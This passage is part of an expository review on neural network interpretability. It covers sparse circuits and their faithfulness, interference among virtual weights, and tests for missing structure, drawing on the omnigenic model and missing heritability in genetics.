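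For each of 20 simple tasks, researchers searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the right answer. They replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. One circuit, which decides whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark, had 12 nodes and 9 connections. Ablating the circuits and leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

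Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues caution that their ablations are an imperfect test of faithfulness. OpenAI adds in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, reproduced the main results on small models trained on children's stories, then showed that the search could find circuits the intact model did not use. In one test, Drori searched for a circuit that would follow a man's name with "is" and a woman's name with "when" where the sentence called for "he" or "she". The model had no reason to have learned this rule, but a circuit of about 30 nodes got it right more than 95 percent of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for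 the real pronoun task.

Other circuits performed real tasks, but not in the way the original model did. One head attended strongly to the name in the sentence in the original model, but equally to every word in the pruned one. It still got the right answer because the only remaining nodes that fed into it responded to names. Some nodes also changed function. One distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the original.

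The most direct evidence came from sentences the search had not used. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun refers to Leo. A circuit could choose "him" because Leo is male, or because Mia is female and the pronoun should be the opposite. Both rules work when the two names differ in gender, as they always did in the sentences Drori used for the search. On new sentences where both names had the same gender, the intact model gave the right pronoun 81 percent of the time, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. Drori ran the search 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those 77 circuits followed the second rule and were almost always wrong on the new sentences.

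A reader of Drori's post suggested that this can happen because a search that can ablate thousands of nodes may find a set whose effects cancel in just the way needed for the right answer. Drori identified another loophole. Pruning shrinks the activations, and the model's final normalization step scales them back up, so a few nodes can have a much larger effect than they did in the intact model. Fixing the scale at its original value made the circuits much larger but did not reliably make them generalize better.

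Drori blames the pruning method and does not conclude that weight-sparse training is a mistake. Drori's tests set ablated nodes to zero, whereas OpenAI's replaced them with averages. Zeroing usually gave smaller circuits, but Drori later suspected that using averages might have been more faithful. Using averages would have required about 100 nodes even for the pronoun task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) supports the value of sparse weights themselves. It found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models had an interpretable function, far more than in ordinary models.

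At least one of OpenAI's circuits has passed a test on new inputs. The circuit averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text to determine whether to close a list with one bracket or two. If the unpruned model works this way, a long enough list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with a single bracket. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues found that the unpruned model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

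## How effects are distributed across a network's weights

A circuit for one task can be small even if the whole network depends on a huge number of weights, since each task may use different ones. Researchers therefore have to score weights across the whole network to find out whether its behaviour depends on a few large contributions or very many small ones. Geneticists faced the same question earlier, when genome-wide association studies (GWAS) began to link traits like height to thousands of variants across the genome.

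### The omnigenic model

Boyle, Li and Pritchard (2017), in *An expanded view of complex traits*, argued that most of the variants behind a disease do not cluster in the genes that control it, contrary to what geneticists had expected. They cited an estimate that between 71 and 100 percent of million-letter stretches of the genome contribute to the heritability of schizophrenia. For height, they estimated that 62 percent of common SNPs show some association. Many of those SNPs are only near a causal variant, but they still estimated that there are more than 100,000 causal variants. The median SNP was associated with a height difference of 0.14 millimetres, a tenth of the figure for a typical hit in a genome-wide association study.

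In schizophrenia, Crohn's disease and rheumatoid arthritis, each functional category of genes contributed to heritability roughly in proportion to its size, so protein binding, the largest category, contributed the most. Variants in DNA that is inactive in the relevant tissue contributed little or nothing.

Their explanation, the omnigenic model, divides the genes active in that tissue into core genes, which affect the trait directly, and peripheral genes, which affect it only by changing the expression of core genes (roughly, how much of their product the cell makes). Regulatory networks in cells are so densely connected that almost any active gene is only a few steps from a core gene. Peripheral genes may outnumber core genes by 100 to 1, so their tiny effects can add up to most of the heritability.

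Liu, Li and Pritchard (2019), in *Trans Effects on Gene Expression Can Drive Omnigenic Inheritance*, turned this idea into an equation. If γⱼ is the effect of core gene j's expression on the trait, the genetic variance of the trait is

Σⱼ γⱼ²Lⱼ + Σⱼ γⱼ²Dⱼ + Σⱼ≠ₖ γⱼγₖCⱼₖ.

Here Lⱼ is the variance in the gene's expression due to variants near the gene, and Dⱼ is the variance due to distant variants, which mostly act through peripheral genes. Cⱼₖ is the genetic covariance between the expression of two core genes, and it comes almost entirely from distant variants. Studies of people, mice, flies and yeast attribute 60 to 90 percent of the heritability of gene expression to distant variants, and Liu and colleagues use 70 percent.

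If core genes vary independently, the third sum is zero and distant variants account for 70 percent of the trait's heritability. If core genes tend to push the trait in the same direction together, that share can approach 100 percent. For example, if 100 core genes each contribute one unit of variance and the average genetic correlation between them is 0.1, the three sums are 30, 70 and 990. Variants near the core genes then account for less than 3 percent of the total.

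Nobody knows whether real core genes are correlated in this way. In the 2018 preprint of Liu, Li and Pritchard's paper, the 10% of gene pairs with the most strongly correlated expression had an average genetic correlation of 0.12. But positive and negative correlations were about equally common overall, so the third sum would be large only if the signs of the correlations matched the directions in which the genes affect the trait.

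### Tests of the model and objections to it

Researchers can test the model best on traits whose core genes they already know. In *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways*, Sinnott-Armstrong, Naqvi and colleagues (2021) studied three such traits, the blood levels of testosterone, IGF-1 (a growth-related protein) and urate (a waste product that the kidneys remove). Of ten genes with a known role in urate transport in the kidneys, eight lay near a GWAS hit. But apart from one urate variant with a major effect, the leading pathways explained only about 10 percent of SNP heritability. The rest came from a background of around 10,000 causal variants per trait.

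This is good evidence that some traits have core genes and that those genes account for little of the heritability. It does not show that the other variants act through the core genes, because Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues lacked the data on distant regulation to check. *Transcripts with high distal heritability mediate genetic effects on complex metabolic traits* supports that part of the model with a study of genetically diverse mice, in which distant regulation accounted for most of the differences in gene expression related to metabolic traits.

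The main criticism is that core genes may not exist for most diseases. Quanta Magazine's *Theory Suggests That All Genes Affect Every Complex Trait* reports that the geneticist Naomi Wray and colleagues called the idea of core genes an unwarranted assumption. Wray thinks most complex diseases may arise from disturbances at countless places in the genome, together with the environment, rather than from a small set of identifiable genes. Boyle and colleagues had acknowledged that some diseases may have no core genes.

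Natural selection also keeps variants with large effects rare, so a gene can be essential to a trait and still explain hardly any of the variation between people. *Simple scaling laws control the genetic architectures of human complex traits* fitted a model of mutation, chance and selection to 95 traits. The traits differed mainly in two parameters, the number of sites where mutations affect the trait and the heritability per site.

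Boyle and colleagues also concluded that most 100,000-letter stretches of the genome contain variants that affect height. That conclusion now looks too broad, since Yengo and colleagues traced nearly all the SNP heritability of height to about a fifth of the genome.

If the omnigenic model is right, the number of effects on a trait depends on what researchers count. A trait might have 100,000 small contributions from variants but only a few hundred from the expression of core genes. Once researchers know those expression levels and the core genes' coding sequences, the peripheral genes add no information about the trait.

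### Expanding a small network into 331 million weights

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured how effects are distributed in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, which they trained on English text and code. They fitted a transcoder with 4,096 features to its MLP, then rewrote the network as virtual weights. A virtual weight is the direct effect of one interpretable unit on another, calculated by multiplying the weight matrices along the path between them.

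On the simplest path, an input token i directly raises or lowers the output score, or logit, of a possible next token j. If eᵢ is the vector the network uses to read in token i, and uⱼ is the vector it uses to score token j, the virtual weight is

w = uⱼ · eᵢ.

The network has 5,120 inputs: 4,096 possible tokens and 1,024 positions in the text. The number of weights in each family is the number of units at one end of the path times the number at the other, multiplied by four if the path uses the network's four attention heads.

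| What the weights connect | Virtual weights (millions) |
|---|---|
| Inputs to output scores, directly | 21.0 |
| Inputs to transcoder features, directly | 21.0 |
| Transcoder features to output scores | 16.8 |
| Inputs to output scores, through attention | 83.9 |
| Inputs to transcoder features, through attention | 83.9 |
| Pairs of inputs, setting how much attention one pays to the other | 104.9 |

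The weights total about 331 million, more than 100 times the original parameter count. These weights and an error term for what the transcoder misses together reproduce the network's output exactly. Turner and colleagues did not score that error, so their results leave out whatever it contains.

The virtual weights cannot vary independently, because every path runs through vectors of only 256 numbers. About 2.1 million numbers in the vectors e and u determine all 16.8 million direct weights from one token to another. Strengthening a useful connection during training therefore also changes others. Turner and colleagues use the term interference weights for virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the network's behaviour.

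### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues gave weights two scores. Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the network's output, whether for better or worse. They estimate the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight, averaged over about 537 million tokens. For a weight w that leads to output token j, the estimate is

½ w² E[s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)],

where s is the activation of the unit the weight comes from, pⱼ is the probability the network gives to token j, and E is the average over the text. The formula resembles the one for the variance that a DNA variant explains, 2p(1 − p)β². In both, the squared size of the effect counts only to the extent that the circumstances let it matter.

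A large weight can therefore have almost no effect. Suppose two weights come from the same token. The first has a size of 2 and leads to a word with a probability of 0.0001. The second has a size of 1 and leads to a word with a probability of 0.2. The second weight has 400 times the effect of the first, though it is half the size.

Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when researchers remove the weight. If the loss falls instead, the weight is harmful. For weights that lead to an output token j, removal changes the loss at each position by

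ln(1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw·[j comes next],

where the bracket is 1 if j really is the next token and 0 otherwise. With pⱼ = 0.2 and sw = 1, removal raises the loss by 0.865 if j comes next and lowers it by 0.135 if it does not. Under those conditions the weight is helpful on balance if j comes next more than 13.5 percent of the time.

Interference is clear when the network processes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After the token "IN", the network correctly predicts "E". But the largest direct weight from "IN" leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The bracket in the formula is therefore always 0, so this positive weight can only raise the loss. The increase is small because other paths make "utions" very unlikely. The weight's effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN".

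When Turner and colleagues ranked the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "utions" dropped out of the top group and "E" rose to second place, behind "T". The top-ranked weights all connected to plausible upper-case continuations. This example doesn't depend on an SAE or transcoder, because each weight connects two tokens.

Ranking weights by raw size works better for some features than for others. For one feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were also among the most helpful. For another, which responds to the ends of French and other European words, the largest weights led to tokens in Arabic script. Ranking by effectiveness moved those weights down the list but still left some harmful weights among the helpful ones.

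One feature responds to line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive direct inputs came from positions in the text, but positions also reached it through attention, and the two sets of inputs almost cancelled, leaving a roughly constant amount. The direct inputs alone therefore made position look more important to the feature than it was. The direct weights that mattered were mostly negative ones from spaces and other whitespace, which kept the feature from responding to them.

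### A continuous range of effects

Turner and colleagues found no clear boundary between effective and ineffective weights. Among the direct weights from "IN", effectiveness varied over ten orders of magnitude, and the median weight was 10,000 times less effective than the most effective one. Across the whole network, 95 percent of the virtual weights had some effect on the output, however small.

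They also measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights, chosen to cover the full range of effectiveness. The least effective weights had a helpfulness near zero, those in the middle included both helpful and harmful weights, and the most effective were all helpful. In each family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

Turner and colleagues then removed weights from the whole network, starting with the least effective, and measured the rise in loss on new text. They measured loss in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

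| Share of virtual weights kept | Number kept | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.070 |

These losses are small. The full network predicts text 4.94 nats better than uniform guessing, and removing 85 percent of the virtual weights reduces that improvement by about 1.4 percent. But performance was much worse when only 1 percent of the virtual weights remained, which is about as many as the original network has parameters.

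Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of a random sample of 7,765 of the 331 million weights over a billion tokens, because measuring all of them would have taken too much computation. About 48 percent were helpful on average and 13 percent had no effect. The combined helpfulness of the helpful weights was about 13 times the combined harm of the harmful ones.

An estimated 2.43 percent of the virtual weights account for 90 percent of the total helpfulness, and 13.6 percent account for 99 percent. Across the whole network, those shares come to about 8 million and 45 million virtual weights, or 2.8 and 15.5 times the original parameter count. The effects are therefore concentrated in a small share of the virtual weights, but a description that kept 90 percent of the helpfulness would still be longer than the network itself.

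These estimates are rough because the 90 percent figure depends on the largest 190 or so weights in the sample, and all the helpfulness scores come from removing one weight at a time. Subtracting the harmful effects in the sample from the helpful ones and scaling up the result gives about 5.7 nats, reasonably close to the true 4.94. Exact agreement would be surprising, since successive weights on one path can each get credit for the same contribution.

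*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) warns that scoring each weight separately ignores how weights interact when researchers remove many at once. It tested rankings of the 16,384 virtual weights in an earlier toy model of interference by removing all but the top-ranked weights at once. With the best ranking, the pruned model had a lower loss than the complete model, as one would expect if some of the removed weights were harmful.

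### When small effects come from the wrong units

Turner and colleagues suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units, and that the same network might need far fewer weights if it were described in different units (another basis). They did not conclude that the network's computation is irreducibly complicated.

For instance, the network might follow the rule that a token ending a word is followed by one that begins a new word. If 1,000 tokens end words and 1,000 begin them, the rule takes a million token-to-token weights. Someone who removed these weights one at a time would find a million tiny effects. If the network had one unit for "ends a word" and another for "begins a word", the rule would take one weight.

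A long tail of small effects can thus be a sign of missing structure, even when every effect is real. This is more plausible here because 2.9 million numbers fully specify the original network, apart from the added transcoder, so the 331 million virtual weights must contain a great deal of repetition. But repetition does not guarantee that a sparse, understandable basis exists, and Turner and colleagues have not found one. They also think a better way of scoring weights would make little difference in the current basis, because so many of the weights are helpful.

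### Larger models

The percentages may not carry over to larger models. This network has one layer and no normalization, so each path is a fixed product of matrices. More layers would add longer paths, and normalization would make the strength of a path depend on the text. The network was also trained on only 98 million tokens, and its loss was still falling. Interference should be more general, because it can arise wherever a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Turner and colleagues caution that their scores do not scale well to frontier models.

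Larger models show signs of the same problem. Anthropic researchers found that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused over millions of tokens because the features at their two ends were never active together. *Circuit Insights* (2025) found that in Google's Gemma 2 2B, one of the strongest connections of a feature for plant-dwelling insects was to a feature for questions and FAQ pages. Neither result shows what share of the weights is helpful or harmful.

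The distribution of effects across a network's weights can also have extreme outliers. *Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the discovery of single "superweights" whose removal destroys a model's function. These are ordinary parameters rather than virtual weights, so they don't contradict Turner and colleagues' results.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from a large model that sparsity depends on the basis. The researchers looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject. In an MLP, each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its own input, and a matrix then mixes the neurons' activations into an output vector. Circuits made of individual neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of entries in the output vector,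 although both describe the same MLPs.

With a better method for estimating each neuron's importance, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness. Neurons were then about as sparse a basis as SAE features, so the better units in this case were already in the network. But Arora and colleagues counted neurons for only one grammatical task, so we don't know from this result how many weights the model needs for everything else.

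Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, searched for better units across a whole network. Their method splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple matrices that each read from one direction and write to another. Its training favours versions of these matrices that the network can do without on most tokens. They applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them in the matrices they split.

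The result had about 10,000 active pieces, of which the network needed an average of 205, or 2.1 percent, at each token. The similarity to Turner and colleagues' 2.43 percent is a coincidence. Bushnaq and colleagues counted the pieces needed for one token, which vary from token to token, whereas Turner and colleagues averaged each weight's helpfulness over all their text. The new basis is more compact in that its 10,000 pieces contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, about as many as the matrices they came from, while the virtual weights expanded Turner and colleagues' network a hundredfold.

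The 205 pieces do not fully account for the network's predictions either. With all the pieces in place, the loss was 2.72, close to the original network's 2.71. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the pieces their method marked as necessary, the loss rose to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff. The original network had reached that level after 8 to 12 percent of its training. The pieces also failed a harsher test, in which an optimizer searched for the most damaging way to weaken those marked unnecessary. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search and 25 after 160 steps.

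## Tests that separate many tiny effects from missing structure

An unexplained remainder may consist of many tiny effects, come from missing structure, or reflect an error in the total. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need tests that would give different results under each one. Running a test on small artificial systems with known workings shows what it can detect.

### Three toy systems

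Each system has 100 known inputs. Every input is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others, and makes its own contribution to an output. Someone has reported that inputs account for 100 units of the output's variance. The known inputs contribute 0.8 units each, or 80 in all, which leaves 20 unexplained. The source of those 20 units differs between the systems:

- System A has 1,000 more inputs, each of which independently contributes 0.02 units.
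- System B also depends on the product of two of the known inputs. The output is higher when these two have the same sign and lower when they differ.
- System C has nothing more to find. Its inputs contribute only 80 units, and the reported total was wrong.

The output also contains random noise, much as a person's height reflects illness and luck. The noise has a variance of 100 in A and B and 120 in C, which brings the output's total variance to 200 in every system. We therefore can't use that variance to tell the systems apart.

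The table shows how five tests would turn out, in units of variance where that applies.

| Test | A: 1,000 tiny effects | B: a product | C: a wrong total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the sample | Rises from 80 to 100 | Stays at 80 | Stays at 80 |
| Estimate the combined effect of all inputs | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Look for a pattern in the residual | None | Depends on one pair of inputs | None |
| Add products of known inputs to the model | 80 | 100 | 80 |
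| Measure the total again | 100 | 100 | 80 |

No single one of these tests gives a different result for each system, but some combinations do. For example, the combined effect and the new total are 100 and 100 in A, 80 and 100 in B, and 80 and 80 in C.

### Larger samples and joint estimates

Suppose researchers test the inputs one at a time, with the same threshold as a GWAS. With 20,000 observations, they would almost certainly find all 100 known inputs and none of the other 1,000 in system A. With 100,000 observations, they would find about 11 of those 1,000, with 300,000 they would find half, and with 600,000 nearly all.

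No sample would be large enough in system B, because the product is equally likely to be +1 or −1 whichever value one input of the pair takes, and so is uncorrelated with any single input. There is nothing to find in system C at any sample size.

But failing to find more inputs is hard to interpret. Going from 20,000 to 50,000 observations would reveal, on average, less than one new input in A, which looks much like the zero in B and C. For height, much larger samples eventually gave the result expected of system A. For a sparse autoencoder, the counterpart of a larger sample is a larger dictionary.

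Researchers can avoid the wait by fitting all the inputs together, as GREML does. With 20,000 observations, a joint fit to all 1,100 inputs in A would estimate their combined contribution at 100 units, give or take about two, without identifying any of the 1,000 small ones. But the data must include the missing inputs. If researchers had measured only the 100 known ones, the estimate would be 80 in every system. Genotyping chips missed much of the contribution of rare variants for the same reason.

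A network's attention heads and neurons can all be listed, whereas nobody has a complete list of its features. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, estimated the effects of such components jointly. They switched off a random 5 or 10 percent of a network's components, recorded its output, and repeated this up to 200,000 times. They fitted a linear regression that gave each component a score. In the largest network, an image classifier, they scored 82,944 components.

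In a test of the scores, their sums predicted the effects of new random ablations more accurately than four other methods did, including one that ablated each component separately. Unlike GREML, the scoring method estimates every individual effect, so it needs many more runs.

### Residuals and richer models

The residual is the output minus the additive prediction. In system B, it averages +4.5 when the two inputs agree and −4.5 when they differ. A plot of the residual against either input alone would show no pattern, so researchers have to check pairs. With 100 inputs there are 4,950 pairs, and a few hundred observations would be enough to find the right one, but a million DNA variants make about 500 billion pairs.

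Geneticists can look for the same pattern in twins without testing pairs of variants. Since fraternal twins share only a quarter of the interaction variance, interactions should make the correlation between identical twins more than twice the correlation between fraternal twins. In System B, the correlations would be 0.50 for identical twins and 0.225 for fraternal twins, so the first would exceed twice the second by 0.05. In Systems A and C, the first would be exactly twice the second.

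Hill, Goddard and Visscher (2008), in *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits*, compared correlations for 86 traits in Australian twins. The correlations averaged 0.58 for identical twins and 0.29 for fraternal twins, the two-to-one ratio expected from additive effects. Interactions would raise this ratio and shared surroundings would lower it, so one could hide the other, but Hill and colleagues thought it unlikely that the two would cancel so exactly. Some traits could still have interactions that don't show up in the average.

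Engels and colleagues ran a similar test when they used linear regression to predict SAE error, but the error that the regression could not predict may include mistakes the SAE introduced as well as structure like that in system B.

Researchers can test for such structure directly by fitting a richer model. With all 4,950 products added, the model explains the full 100 units in B and gains no real explanatory power in A or C. They have to check this on new data, because in a fit to 20,000 observations the useless products would appear to explain about a quarter of the remaining variance by chance. In genetics, the extra terms represent dominance and interactions between genes. In networks, they include the pairs of features that Kamath and colleagues used to explain attention.

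### Measuring the total again

Researchers can check the total in each toy system by running it twice with the same inputs. The noise differs between the runs, so whatever the two outputs have in common comes from the inputs. The average product of the two outputs' deviations from the mean is 100 in A and B and 80 in C.

They can learn more by changing some of the inputs between runs. Let ρ be the correlation between an input's values in the two runs. The average product of the outputs is then

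V₁ρ + V₂ρ² + V₃ρ³ + …,

where V₁ is the variance from single inputs, V₂ the variance from interactions between pairs, V₃ from triples, and so on.

| Correlation between inputs | A: 100ρ | B: 80ρ + 20ρ² | C: 80ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| ½ | 50 | 45 | 40 |

This version of the test separates all three systems without identifying any of the inputs. Twin studies use the same two levels of similarity, since identical twins correspond to a correlation of 1 and fraternal twins to ½. For system B, the twin formula would give 2 × (100 − 45) = 110 units, an example of phantom heritability.

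The formula comes from Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*. They studied how a trained network's output depends on which examples were in its training data. They could estimate how well an additive model would fit, without fitting one, by comparing networks trained on overlapping random subsets. The number of training runs needed to reach a given accuracy in this estimate does not grow with the number of examples.

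The outputs agreed closely, with a score above 0.9 out of 1, for about 44 percent of 1,000 test examples. That suggests a good additive fit, although the score also includes any part of the output that doesn't depend on the training data. The same calculation should work if researchers ablate overlapping sets of components instead of training examples.

Human geneticists cannot repeat a person's life under different conditions, so they re-estimate total heritability with family-based designs such as sibling regression. The equivalent for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is to recalculate the score without the dominant direction.

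### Bounding the effects a circuit search has missed

Circuit researchers often need to know whether their search missed an important component. The direct method is activation patching, which replaces one component's activation with its value on another prompt and measures the change in the output. Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, and patching each one takes a separate run.

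Attribution patching is a faster method that uses gradients to estimate all these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass through the network. It can miss large effects, for instance when a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its effect through later layers. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, corrected some of these failures and devised a check for the rest, which works by patching random subsets:

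1. Include each component in a subset with probability p, and patch the whole subset at once.

2. Record the change in the output, and repeat with many random subsets.

3. For each component, take the average change over the subsets that included it and subtract the average over those that did not. If effects simply add, the other components cancel out on average, and the difference estimates this component's effect.

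4. From the spread of the results, calculate the largest effect that any component outside the search's top 1,024 could plausibly have.

Every run gives information about every component, so the check needs far fewer runs than patching components one by one. In one test, the bound settled fairly quickly at the size of the largest effect the search had missed. In another, where the search had missed nothing large, the bound kept falling as the number of runs grew.

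The bound applies to each missed effect, not to their sum. In system A, each of the 1,000 small inputs moves the output by 0.14 from its average, compared with 0.89 for a known input. Researchers could rule out any missed input with an effect above 0.2 and still be missing the full 20 units. With billions of neurons, effects below even a very low bound could add up to a large total.

Interactions distort the estimates by an amount that depends on p. Suppose both inputs of the pair in system B start at +1 and patching switches them to −1. Switching one alone changes the product's contribution by 8.9. The average change over random subsets is 8.9 × (1 − 2p), because switching the other input too restores the product. The method would recover 80 percent of the change at p = 0.1 and none of it at p = ½. Kramár and colleagues show that, under a simple model of interactions, the bias is proportional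 to p, which is a reason to patch small subsets.

The method also averages over prompts, so a component that matters on only a few prompts gets a low score, however important it is on those. Rare variants have the same problem in a GWAS. Kramár and colleagues saw a few such components, which mattered only for one particular name or object.

### Why a good additive fit does not prove an additive mechanism

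System B is an extreme case, because an additive model misses the product entirely only when both inputs are equally likely to be +1 or −1. If each were +1 in 90 percent of observations, the additive model would capture 78 percent of the product's variance, so most of the interaction would look additive.

The same thing happens with a logical AND. Suppose an output is 1 when two inputs are both on and 0 otherwise, and each input is independently on with probability p. The output's variance is p²(1 − p²). Turning one input on raises the output by p on average, because that is how often the other input is on. The best additive model therefore gives each input a slope of p. Each input has a variance of p(1 − p), so together they explain 2p³(1 − p). Dividing by the total variance gives

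additive share = 2p / (1 + p).

| How often each input is on | How often both are on | Variance of the output | Additive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 0.154 | 95% |
| 50% | 25% | 0.188 | 67% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.0099 | 18% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001 | 2% |

The mechanism is the same in every row. *Why epistasis is important for tackling complex human disease genetics* makes a similar distinction for genes, where the variance due to interactions depends on how common the variants are but the way the genes interact does not.

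An additive model that fits well can therefore fail badly when the distribution of inputs changes. A model fitted to data where each input is on 90 percent of the time predicts 0.99 when both are on, 0.09 when one is on and −0.81 when neither is. The last prediction is far from the true value of 0, but this barely affects the fit because both inputs are off only 1 percent of the time. If each input is instead on 10 percent of the time, both are off in 81 percent of cases, and the same model's mean squared error is about 54 times the variance of the true output.

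Experiments on plants show that genes can interact strongly even when most of the genetic variance is additive. Monnahan and Kelly (2015), in *Epistasis Is a Major Determinant of the Additive Genetic Variance in Mimulus guttatus*, measured floral traits in monkeyflowers for all nine combinations of genotypes at each of 11 pairs of locations in the genome. Interactions were abundant, yet most of the genetic variance was probably additive.

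Hill and colleagues calculated the additive share of genetic variance for several kinds of interaction between genes. When a trait requires the right variant at both of two genes, the additive share is 57 percent if all variants have a frequency of one half. It rises to about 75 percent with the spread of frequencies expected when mutation and chance determine them. They concluded that interactions between genes are unlikely to produce much interaction variance. But in their model with 100 interchangeable genes, any one of which was enough to produce the trait, the additive share was effectively zero under every distribution of frequencies they tried.

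Huang and Mackay (2016), in *The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred from Variance Component Analysis*, object to drawing any conclusions about mechanism from such shares. The usual analysis lets additive terms explain as much variance as they can, then assigns what is left to dominance and interactions. Huang and Mackay reversed the order, coding the DNA data as if the less common form of every variant were recessive, and separately as if randomly chosen pairs of variants interacted. Both codings explained a substantial estimated share of the variance in human height, higher than the additive coding did.

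Their result also means that a model built on interactions can fit well even if the mechanism is additive. It would be more convincing if interactions improved predictions for new people after the additive terms had explained all they could.

The AND formula also helps to interpret Shah and colleagues' accurate predictions for networks. They fitted their scores with 90 or 95 percent of components left on, and at those rates the effect of an AND between two components is 95 to 97 percent additive. We would therefore expect additive predictions to be accurate even for a network full of ANDs. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the additive form is wrong.

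Backup components act as an OR and show the opposite pattern. An OR fails only when both inputs are off, so its additive share follows the same formula, with the probability of being off in place of p. When 90 percent of components are on, only 18 percent of an OR's variance is additive. But both components are rarely off together, so the OR has only about a sixteenth of the variance of an AND. An additive model could therefore miss many backup routes and still predict most ablations well.

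Learned features are usually inactive. If two features are each active on 1 percent of tokens and the network responds only when both are active, an additive model would capture 2 percent of the response's variance and leave the rest in the remainder. If the network instead responded when either feature was active, the additive model would capture more than 99 percent. For rare features, an additive model therefore misses most of a response that requires both features, even though it captures a response to either one well.

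Genetics is therefore a poor guide to how additive the effects of features should be. Hill and colleagues averaged over variants whose trait-raising form was as likely to be common as rare, whereas nearly all features are rare. Average scores on ordinary text would not reveal the problem either, because the two features would both be active on only one token in 10,000. Researchers would have to choose text in which they occur together.

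The 2 percent figure assumes that the features are independent, and many are not. If the two features are each active on 1 percent of tokens, but half of each feature's tokens also activate the other, the additive share rises to 67 percent. The share an additive account misses depends on both how often the features occur together and how rare they are.

### Where the comparison breaks down

No published work seems to compare missing heritability directly with what SAEs and circuits leave unexplained. The parallel is inferred from the evidence in each field and has not been established.

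Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, borrowed the terms "monogenic" and "polygenic" from genetics to describe how language models improve as they grow. On some tokens, the loss drops suddenly at one model size, as if the prediction depended on a single skill. On most tokens, it falls at several sizes, which, if their theory is right, would mean that many skills contribute. But the theory is about what a model has learned, and a researcher may fail to explain a skill that the model has.

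Chris Olah's *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021) compares neurons that respond to several unrelated things with genes that have several unrelated effects, but it does not discuss heritability. Slate Star Codex's *The Omnigenic Model As Metaphor For Life* applies the idea of many small causes to psychiatry and economics, but not to neural networks. The forum post *Lurking in the Noise* also comes close to the subject by comparing tricks hidden in compact genomes with the small part of a model's behaviour that transcoders fail to capture.

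Interpretability researchers can calculate a network's output exactly, whereas geneticists have to estimate the total they are trying to explain. If system C were a network without noise, researchers would see at once that the known inputs left nothing unexplained. Interpretability researchers can still choose a misleading total, but they can correct it without collecting new data.

The units differ too, because an SAE has to learn its features while DNA variants are given. *Methodological disaster zone*, an essay on such methods, points out that more than one set of features can give a perfect reconstruction at the same level of sparsity.

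This weakens the test of enlarging the dictionary. In system B, let a and b equal 1 when the two inputs are +1 and 0 when they are −1. Their product can then be written as

4ab − 2a − 2b + 1.

If a larger dictionary learns one new feature for "both inputs are +1", which is ab, the expression becomes a sum of separate features. The remainder falls to zero, as it would if the SAE had found an ordinary missing input. A larger genome scan could not make B additive unless geneticists added the combination to their list of variants. When the explained share grows with dictionary size, the remainder may therefore contain missing structure that the SAE is memorizing case by case.

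Interpretability researchers can also intervene on any component, while geneticists rely on chance to vary a person's DNA. But Shah and colleagues caution that ablating a component pushes the network's activations outside their usual range, so it is not equivalent to removing the component. Geneticists at least observe inherited variants under natural conditions.

Finally, heritability measures differences between people, so a gene that is identical in everyone adds nothing to it, even if nobody could grow without it. The variance an SAE explains has the same limitation because it measures differences between tokens. Circuit researchers want to know how a network produces its answer, so a good statistical fit is not enough for them. A polygenic score can usefully predict height even if it misrepresents how genes interact, but a circuit does not meet the researchers' goal if it gives the right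 answers by a rule the network does not use, as many of Drori's did.
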